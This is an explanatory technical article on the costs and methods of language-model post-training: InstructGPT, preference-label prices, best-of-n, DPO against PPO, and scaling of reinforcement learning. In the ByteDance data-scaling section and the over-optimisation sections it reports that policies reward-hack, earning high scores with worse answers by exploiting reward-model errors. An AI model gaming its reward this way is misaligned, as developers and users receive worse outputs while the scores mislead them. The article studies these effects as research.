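InstructGPT is still the best-known public account of the resources this training needs and the benefits it brings. Its reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. That is 1.6% of the pretraining computation, a far higher share than in the example above, partly because GPT-3 was pretrained on only 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the 15 trillion assumed there.

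The benefit was large for the money. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples to get it to follow instructions. This is perhaps the fairer comparison, because adding examples requires no training.

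In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted these preferences into the extra pretraining that would have produced the same improvement. They estimated that matching the gain from SFT over prompting with examples would take more than 30 times as much computation, and that matching the further gain from reinforcement learning would multiply this by more than 130, for a total increase of over 3,900-fold.

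Davidson and colleagues consider that figure too optimistic, because it is based on labellers' preferences, which the training had directly optimised, and many standard language benchmarks showed no gain. They also warn that such a figure can be high simply because extra pretraining does little for the task. A larger GPT-3 knew more but was not much better at following instructions. The result shows that reinforcement learning was a cheap way to fix that fault, but it did not make a 1.3-billion-parameter model equal to a much larger one in knowledge or reasoning.

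### The alignment tax

Training an assistant to suit its users can make it worse at other tasks, a loss known as the *alignment tax*. InstructGPT, for example, got worse at reading comprehension, translation and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Ouyang and colleagues worried that if the tax is high, people may choose a more capable model that has not had the training.

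Mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning raised HellaSwag performance above GPT-3's level but left reading comprehension and translation below it. Raising the KL penalty held down the reward and did not restore the lost performance. The penalty probably failed to do so because it measures divergence only on answers to the training prompts, which included little translation or formal reading comprehension.

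Training on the pretraining text may have used most of the computation. The run included eight passages of this text per rollout, or about 2 million in total. If every passage filled GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, training on them at 6N operations per token would account for about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days.

### The price of a comparison

As of 2026, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 50,000 comparisons would cost $50,000 to $500,000 from people and under $500 from AI. Assuming GPUs rent for $3 an hour, Yan and colleagues' slower run comes to about $1,700, so a modest set of human labels could cost far more than a training run that uses it. The gap is smaller for larger models. At the best speed in *LlamaRL*, 400,000 answers from the 405-billion-parameter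 policy would take about 3,300 GPU-hours, or roughly $10,000. Developers may also use one set of labels for many runs.

AI comparisons were already cheaper than human ones in 2023. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that comparing two summaries costs $0.67 with a human and $0.06 with an AI. The human figure is based on reading 304 words at a commercial rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. It excludes the cost of training annotators and any premium for experts. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports actual spending of $100 for about 50,000 AI comparisons and $720 for human feedback that included 2,000 comparisons, or at most 36 cents per human comparison. The human labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

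Checking labels adds to the cost of training. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three annotators judged each pair for a combined ¥6.3, whereas an AI model could label all nine answers to a prompt for ¥0.32. The AI labels were noticeably less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A more careful labelling procedure improved overall accuracy by 9.75% for an extra ¥0.03 per prompt.

*HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset from Nvidia, took a lot of human work for its size. About 1,000 annotators took part, with up to five assessing each answer, and the team kept only the three assessments that agreed best. After further filtering, the team had discarded about half of all annotations and had 10,681 prompts left, each with two answers. That is far fewer than the 64,000 or so comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, or the 33,000 prompts with ranked answers behind InstructGPT. OpenAI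 hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and, to save money, collected only one contractor's judgement on most comparisons, so there was seldom a way to tell from the data where labellers would have disagreed.

AI labels differ from human labels in their errors as well as their price. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Buying more labels averages out the noise but doesn't reduce a bias that all the labels share. Lambert suggests that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human labels later.

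Outsiders can't calculate the full cost of training a leading assistant. Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, and knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Even open datasets can be vague about pay. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the pay of some of its annotators as "fair and competitive". The cost of failed experiments is also unclear. Ouyang and colleagues gave the computation used for their SFT and reinforcement learning models, but wrote only that the whole project, including labels and experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3.

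## Can cheaper methods match it?

Developers can use preference comparisons without a full reinforcement learning run. They can sample several answers and show the user the best one, fine-tune the model on those best answers, or train directly on the comparisons. These methods are simpler than PPO, and some nearly match it. In most of the careful studies, though, training on answers the model itself generates during training gives better results.

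### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n sampling, the SFT model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The developer only needs to train the reward model and can change n at any time. But each request takes n times as much compute to generate, plus the compute for scoring. The user also can't start reading until all n answers are complete.

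The weights stay the same, but the user sees a different distribution of answers, so best-of-n has a divergence from the reference policy. To calculate it, give each answer a percentile u, the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score lower. If ties are negligible, a random answer's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. The winner's probability density is therefore n u^(n−1). The original density is 1 everywhere, so n u^(n−1) is also the ratio of new probability to old. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

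KL = ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n over the winning answers. For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Each further doubling of n doubles the compute but adds only about 0.7 nats.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound, because ties can make the true divergence smaller. If a prompt has only two possible answers, both equally likely, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, so the divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound and extends the approach to other measures of divergence.

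Best-of-n is also closely related to the KL-penalised objective. The ratio n u^(n−1) equals n exp((n − 1) ln u), which is the ideal solution for a reward of ln u with β = 1/(n − 1), or about 0.067 for n = 16. This reward depends only on an answer's rank, so the top answer gets the same boost whether it beats the others narrowly or by a wide margin.

### When training becomes cheaper

The 8-billion-parameter PPO run in the previous section took 3.2 × 10^19 operations. Writing sixteen 500-token answers and scoring them with a reward model of the same size takes 2.56 × 10^14 operations per request, whereas a trained policy needs 8 × 10^12 to write one answer. After about 129,000 requests, the extra operations equal those used in the PPO run.

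Measured times put the break-even point even lower. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model using one machine with eight A100 GPUs. Best-of-16 took about four hours for 20,000 prompts, and PPO reached its best performance in under two. At those speeds, PPO makes up its training time after about 11,000 requests. Neither estimate includes failed runs, but even ten of them would raise the larger estimate only to about 1.4 million requests, which a popular assistant would soon pass. Best-of-n makes more sense for small volumes, for testing a reward model, or for requests that justify the extra computation.

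The methods also differ in quality. The team measured how often judges preferred each method's answers to those of Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. They ran the experiment once with human feedback and once with language models imitating human annotators.

| Method | Win rate, human feedback | Win rate, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuning on best samples | 45.7% | 41.9% |
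| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DPO | not tested | 46.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of just under 2 points. Best-of-n performed best with n at about 16. With human feedback, best-of-16 won 51% of comparisons, so the extra computation for best-of-1,024 did not improve the result. Some of the gain over SFT may also reflect a preference for longer answers. Human annotators chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and best-of-16 roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters.

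### Fine-tuning on the best samples

A compromise is to run best-of-n once on a set of training prompts and then fine-tune the model on the winning answers. The fine-tuned model needs to generate only one answer per request. If it imitated the winning answers perfectly, it would reproduce the best-of-n distribution.

Dubois and colleagues found that this method, which they call expert iteration, trailed best-of-n by 3 to 6 points. With human feedback, it barely improved on SFT. It also took longer than PPO, with about four hours of sampling and up to an hour of fine-tuning. It probably did poorly partly because it discards 15 of every 16 answers, whereas PPO also learns from bad answers by making them less probable.

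Developers can avoid sampling new answers during training by scoring answers they already have. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model and 100,000 answers. One method, filtering, trained the model only on answers with above-average scores. Another, conditional alignment, put each answer's score in the prompt during training and set that score to 5.0 when the model was in use.

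| Method | A100 GPU-hours | Average GPT-4 rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting model | – | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 27.5 | 6.05 |
| Conditional alignment | 65 | 7.06 |
| PPO | 730 | 7.02 |

Conditional alignment matched PPO using 9% of the GPU time, but the comparison probably exaggerates the saving. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully optimised their PPO system, which did not use asynchronous generation. The PPO run in *AlpacaFarm* used under 16 GPU-hours on a model of similar size, though with a smaller set of prompts. The match in quality may also not generalise. Dubois and colleagues tried a simpler kind of conditioning, which marked answers only as preferred or not, and the model's win rate in simulation was 32.4%, below that of SFT.

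### DPO: training on the comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the equation that links a reward to the ideal policy, π*, under the penalised objective:

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / reference(y) ) + β ln Z.

DPO treats the policy being trained, π, as the ideal policy for some unknown reward. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β ln Z cancels:

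P(a preferred to b) = σ( β ln( π(a) / reference(a) ) − β ln( π(b) / reference(b) ) ).

The reward model's loss then becomes a loss for the policy:

loss = −ln σ( β ln( π(chosen) / reference(chosen) ) − β ln( π(rejected) / reference(rejected) ) ).

The quantity β ln(π(y)/reference(y)) is the policy's *implicit reward* for an answer. When training begins, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the chosen answer's probability while halving the rejected answer's. The gap between their implicit rewards is then 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, which raises the prediction to 53.5% and lowers the loss to 0.63. Predicting a vote of 69 to 31 requires a gap of 0.8, so the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's must grow by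 a factor of e^8, or about 3,000.

Each update raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to produce degenerate text.

### What DPO saves and what it loses

DPO removes the reward model, the critic and the slow generation of fresh answers. In the previous section's 8-billion-parameter example, the policy and reference policy need 80 gigabytes of memory, half of PPO's 160. Training on 100,000 comparisons between 500-token answers takes 8N operations per token (6N to update the policy and 2N for the reference policy), or 6.4 × 10^18 in total. The PPO run takes five times as many, excluding the training of its reward model.

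DPO's measured compute saving over PPO can be modest. In *AlpacaFarm*, DPO took up to three hours on four GPUs and PPO up to two hours on eight, so the upper limits are 12 and 16 GPU-hours. DPO doesn't reduce the cost of preference labels.

DPO's main disadvantage is that it gets no feedback on the policy's current answers. It trains only on the answers in its dataset, and its loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Both answers can therefore become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability then goes to answers that nobody has compared.

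Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example with three possible answers. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero. The dataset contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is zero, so a policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises it. PPO's KL penalty rules that policy out. Real language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but DPO can still favour answers that the reference policy would almost never write.

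### PPO against DPO

In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. PPO did better in two larger comparisons in 2024.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, once with DPO and once with PPO on each of five preference datasets, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, but by an average of only 0.7 points. It beat DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning, which may explain their higher reasoning scores.

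The choice of data mattered far more. Training with DPO on each of 14 datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. A developer with a fixed budget could reasonably choose DPO and spend the savings on better comparison data.

Xu and colleagues found a wider gap. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, and GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% after PPO and 15.2% after SFT alone. After DPO it solved none and produced many meaningless fragments of code. PPO's reward in that experiment came from running tests, so the result is weaker evidence about learned reward models.

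PPO also needed careful tuning, and a test without it would have made PPO look harmful. On the easier problems in another coding benchmark, APPS, the team's basic version of PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages restored it to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference policy raised it to 44.4%.

### How much fresh answers matter

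DPO can also train on fresh answers. In *iterative* or *online* DPO, the current policy writes several answers, a reward model picks a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss. This brings back some of the work that DPO originally avoided, because the developer again needs a reward model and has to keep generating answers.

When Xu and colleagues used iterative DPO for dialogue, PPO's lead narrowed to 36% of comparisons won and 28% lost, with 36% tied. In a separate safety experiment, they started from a model trained on unrelated instructions, and only 55.4% of its answers were safe after ordinary DPO. Fine-tuning the model first on safe answers from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%. PPO's answers were similarly safe and much more helpful.

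A Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), also found that training on fresh answers worked clearly better than training on a fixed dataset. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed dataset could explain the gap by itself. Policies trained on fixed data became better at telling which of two answers was preferable but worse at writing good ones.

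In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta directly varied the freshness of the answers. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they ran one set of experiments on real user requests with a learned reward model, and another on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. GPT-4o judged the answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval score corrects for length.

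| Training method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| DPO, answers generated once | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every step | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

The version with fixed answers also used the reward model to choose its pairs, so the experiment isolates the benefit of fresh answers. That benefit was large. The difference between online DPO and GRPO was small, and which one scored higher depended on the benchmark. Updating the generator every 10 steps kept most of the benefit and lets developers generate answers in large parallel batches. Updating it every 100 steps worked well for mathematics but was unstable with the learned reward model. Online DPO on user requests alone improved results on those requests but reduced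 the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

A more recent comparison found that the advantage depends on the task. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. At 0.5 billion, it scored slightly below DPO. On MATH, a harder test that the models had not trained on, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li did not run online training on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so the study didn't test whether its advantage lasts at larger sizes.

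The same study tested 20 versions of the DPO loss, including the original, with five runs of each. No alternative was significantly better than the original, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse at 1.5 billion parameters. But SimPO came first among the fixed-data methods at 7 billion, so a ranking from small models may not hold for larger ones.

Open models have used both DPO and reinforcement learning. Ivison and colleagues attribute DPO's popularity among open developers to its ease of use, and list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the models trained with it. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, used GRPO, and Lanchantin and colleagues note that its training included tasks without verifiable answers. Amazon's Rufus-Air also used GRPO. GRPO doesn't train a critic, and a reward model was publicly available, so two of the training steps that DPO was designed to avoid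 were already unnecessary.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same gap in implicit reward. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 provided the gold reward by comparing the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

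For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. With a small β, which allows more divergence, the models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant and showed little or no decline with IPO.

The results fit the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's win rates in place of their gold reward. But a simple quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well, so the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for their formula.

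The implicit reward explains this. A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, and many different policies can fit it equally well. For example, suppose two labellers disagree about answers a and b, which are equally likely under the reference policy. DPO's loss is lowest when a and b remain equally likely. A policy that writes each half the time meets that condition, but so does one that almost never writes either and produces some third answer instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an error in the reward model affects the policy only if the policy finds and exploits it, whereas DPO defines the implicit reward by the policy's own probabilities, so an error in one is automatically an error in the other.

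Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate. A developer who chooses DPO to save money therefore still has to pay for an independent check on the answers to know when to stop training.

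## What does extra computation buy?

A developer with extra computation can sample more answers to each prompt, train on more prompts, or use a larger reward model or policy. With a learned reward model, most of these help at first, but the gains soon shrink. When the reward comes from checking against a known answer, training keeps improving the policy for longer, but these gains level off too.

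### Returns with a learned reward model

Hou and colleagues reported the broadest test of learned reward models in December 2024. They trained more than 20 models, using policies and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters and over 200,000 prompts. About 40% of their data was open-ended chat and the rest was mathematics and code. A single reward model covered all three domains, learning chat from preference comparisons, and mathematics and code from labels marking each answer right or wrong.

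In the main experiment, PPO sampled between 1 and 16 answers per prompt. The batch grew in proportion, so runs with more answers per prompt made the same number of updates but used more answers in each. The biggest improvements came from increasing the number of answers from one to four. These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter policy on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), coding (LiveCodeBench), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU).

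| Training | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| **4 answers per prompt** | | | | | | |
| PPO, 9B reward model | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| GRPO, 9B reward model | 51.5 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 86.1 | 70.3 | 52.0 |
| PPO, 32B reward model | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, 32B reward model | 52.8 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 86.9 | 72.0 | 53.6 |
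| **16 answers per prompt** | | | | | | |
| PPO, 9B reward model | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, 9B reward model | 52.6 | 31.7 | 22.8 | 86.1 | 72.2 | 53.1 |
| PPO, 32B reward model | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 32B reward model | 52.7 | 33.9 | 24.5 | 87.0 | 71.4 | 53.9 |

PPO and GRPO finished with similar average scores, never more than 0.3 points apart. With four answers per prompt, moving to the larger reward model raised the average by 1.2 points for PPO and 1.6 for GRPO. Keeping the smaller reward model and going from four to sixteen answers per prompt raised it by 0.7 and 1.1. With the larger reward model, the extra answers added only 0.1 and 0.3, which could easily be noise.

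The larger reward model was also the cheaper purchase. GRPO with a 9-billion-parameter policy and reward model takes about 108 billion operations per token. Swapping in the 32-billion-parameter reward model raises that to 154 billion, an increase of 43%, whereas quadrupling the answers adds 300%. (Neither figure includes training the reward model.)

These tests all have right answers. The study's best evidence about ordinary assistant work comes from AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of more open-ended requests, where the results were the opposite of those in the table. The smaller reward model did clearly better, and performance dropped significantly at 16 answers per prompt. The team suspected that the larger reward model had overfitted the noise in its preference data.

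Training on more prompts helped little. The reward rose steadily throughout the run, but results on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly and then levelled off.

Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the decline wasn't only due to the policy being larger than its reward model. Larger policies start with higher scores, which leaves them less room to improve.

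### Choosing prompts instead of adding them

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added five million new prompts to an existing million, covering mathematics, code, creative writing and other tasks. The overall score of their 25-billion-parameter model was 37.7 with or without the new prompts, perhaps because they were too similar to the old ones. The score peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

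To find out why, the team examined the rewards. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference and gave 0.5 if the two were equally good. The reference was a known solution for reasoning problems and the best of several answers from the SFT model for other tasks. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which suggested that the policy nearly always beat the reference. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and had earned their scores by reward hacking. The hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

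Their selection rule, Pre-PPO, therefore keeps the prompts with the *lowest* scores. It has four steps:

1. Score the model's answers to the new prompts.
2. Normalise the scores within each domain, because mathematics and creative writing have different typical scores.
3. Keep the bottom 10%.
4. Add those prompts to the original million and train again.

The policy can still learn from the remaining prompts and has not yet found a way to exploit the reward model on them. Keeping the bottom 20% or 50% noticeably lowered performance, so most of the five million prompts harmed training.

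The team combined this rule with a second change, training on code and mathematics first. Together they raised the overall score by 1.1 points for both the 25-billion-parameter model and one of about 150 billion. On a harder test the two models gained 1.2 and 1.4 points respectively, and prompt selection contributed 1.1 of the larger model's 1.4. Human evaluators' overall score for the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. The researchers chose the prompts with the smaller model and reused them for the larger one, which reduced the computation needed.

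A low score can also mean that a prompt is faulty, or that the reward model can't judge it. Amazon's Rufus-Air team found that complex prompts made results worse because the reward model couldn't judge them. Hard prompts helped in ByteDance's work, possibly because its reward model had a reference answer to compare against.

### Returns when answers can be checked

Training on verifiable rewards has absorbed far more computation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics problems, including a single run of 100,000. They found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

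R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R_0 is the pass rate before training, and R_C is the pass rate after training with computation C. A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a policy starts at 0.31, its ceiling is 0.61 and B is 2. It reaches 0.46 after C_mid, 0.58 (90% of the possible gain) after three times C_mid, and 0.607 after ten times C_mid. Going from three to ten times C_mid takes more computation than all the training before it, but adds less than 0.03.

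The curve is useful because a developer can fit it early in a run. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, and its prediction closely matched the next 50,000. Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that this kind of curve predicts how one run will continue, whereas pretraining laws predict results across models of different sizes.

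The ceiling depends on how the developer trains. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that generated the answers and the software that updated the weights had been calculating slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised it. The much larger Llama 4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Several other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the run approached its ceiling. Methods that did best with little computation sometimes did worse than others with more, so a developer who relies on a short trial can pick the wrong method unless they extrapolate the curve.

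Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied model size directly, training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They fitted the error rate L with a power law:

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N).

N is the number of parameters, E(N) is a constant for each model size, and k(N) measures how efficiently a model of that size learns. In one fit, K_max is 0.135 and N_0 is 13.1 billion. With those values, ten times the computation removes about 10% of a 7-billion-parameter model's errors, 20% at 32 billion and 23% at 72 billion. Larger models learn more efficiently, but the improvement levels off beyond about 32 billion parameters. A smaller model can also take more training steps with the same computation, and at low computation budgets the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion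 one.

This seems to contradict the finding that larger policies gain less. Part of the difference comes from how the gains are measured. A model whose error rate falls from 40% to 30% gains ten percentage points and loses a quarter of its errors, while one that goes from 10% to 7% gains only three points but loses 30% of its errors. The rewards also differed, since Tan and colleagues rewarded only a correct final answer.

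They also found that the number of unique problems mattered less than the total amount of training. For the same total, repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, though 100 repetitions caused overfitting. Code and science results barely changed, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles, so a developer can't count on mathematics training to improve an assistant's other answers.

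### How many answers per prompt?

With verifiable rewards, sampling far more than four answers per problem can improve results. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divided a run's sampling budget into problems per batch, answers per problem and number of updates, whose product is the total number of answers. They tested 8 to 2,048 answers per problem. The best number rose with the budget, then levelled off. In runs with 32 problems per batch, 512 answers per problem did better than any larger number. Changing the number of problems per batch had much less effect.

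Sampling many answers per problem can help when problems are hard. If a policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of four answers contains a correct one only 4% of the time. In the other 96% of groups, all the answers are wrong and receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing about correctness. A group of 512 contains a correct answer 99% of the time. On easier problems, extra answers mainly made the policy more consistent. Learned reward models rarely give tied scores, so this reason for sampling hundreds of answers doesn't apply to them.

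In these experiments, as in those of Hou and colleagues, more answers per prompt could also mean larger batches. When Khatri and colleagues held the total batch fixed and varied the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32, the curves hardly changed. Some of the benefit of extra answers may therefore come from the larger batch.

### Does reward-model error explain the limits?

Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate rewards may be why their method does not scale. ByteDance's results support this. On tasks scored by a verifier, for example by running code, test results improved throughout training. With a reward model that was given a known solution, they improved until about step 2,800. With a reward model that had no known solution, they began to fall after about step 2,100. But the tasks also differed, and creative writing may be harder to improve than code for reasons unrelated to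 the reward.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a more controlled test on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies with online DPO, using language models of different sizes as judges. They then rated the stories through paired comparisons, as in chess ratings, with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge picking the winners. When the training judges gave verdicts without written reasoning, the five best checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 1,467 when trained with a judge of the same size and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. A larger judge can therefore help even when the current one is already as large as the policy. However, the final ratings came from a model trained on Reddit votes, not from people reading the new stories.

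Reward error can't be the whole explanation, because runs with verifiable rewards level off too. Random errors also do surprisingly little damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports runs in which the verifier was made to give wrong verdicts on a fixed share of both correct and incorrect answers. The best average unit-test reward was 0.892 with 5% errors and 0.869 with 30%. With 50% errors, the verdicts carried no information about correctness, and the reward still peaked at 0.781. Measured from that rough baseline, the run with 30% errors kept about four fifths of the gain seen with 5% errors. These figures come from a single random seed. A learned reward model's errors are also not random, so the policy can learn to exploit them.

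Optimisation may also limit the gains. Hou and colleagues found that best-of-n with the same reward model improved much more than PPO did, so the reward model could select better answers than the policy had learned to write. The effect of numerical precision on the ceiling also suggests a limit in optimisation, because precision is unrelated to the reward.

A third possibility is that policies stop producing varied enough answers. Shen and colleagues found that the diversity of answers fell continuously during training, which leaves fewer differences for the reward to act on. Cheng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a fixed model trained on a fixed set of problems eventually learns all it can from them.

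A plateau is therefore weak evidence of a bad reward model. A fall in quality while the reward keeps rising is much stronger evidence.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation among a larger policy, more sampling, more updates and more compute-intensive feedback. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO and low-rank adapters. Larger models left room for far fewer updates. At the largest compute budget, one setting allowed 140 updates for the smallest model but only 30 for the largest.

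The highest-reward runs of the 3-billion-parameter policy used about 72% of their computation for updates when simple rules supplied the reward, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored each reasoning step.

These percentages may follow almost entirely from how operations are counted, so treating them as targets would be a mistake. Every run sampled two answers per prompt. If the policy trains once on each token it generates, generation takes 2N operations per token and the update takes about 5.1N (6N, less the paper's discount for adapters). Updates therefore take 72% of the total (5.1/7.1), however well the run goes. Adding a 7-billion-parameter reward model lowers that share to about 43%.

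The study shows that feedback can be a major expense, but it gives little guidance on which division is best. The best accuracies under the five kinds of reward ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, where chance alone produces a standard error of about 2 points. The best setting also depended on the measure. Final-answer accuracy was often highest with the most updates, while scores from a common judge of reasoning quality were highest at a middle setting. Of the formulas Wilhelm and Kao tested for predicting the reward in their initial runs, the most accurate was a constant that did not depend on the division.

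### An order of spending

For a learned reward model, the evidence supports starting with about four answers per prompt, or eight if enough compute is available. Hou and colleagues recommend the same range. Further compute should go next to a larger reward model, but this should first be tested on the kinds of request the assistant will receive, because the larger model did worse on AlignBench. Best-of-n sampling can test this with little compute. If choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers doesn't improve quality, a long training run against the same scores probably won't either.

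After that, filtering the prompts makes more sense than collecting millions more. Longer training comes last, and only while an independent check still shows improvement. Where answers are verifiable, the order changes because longer runs and many more answers per prompt become worthwhile, and a developer can fit a curve to the early results before paying for the rest.

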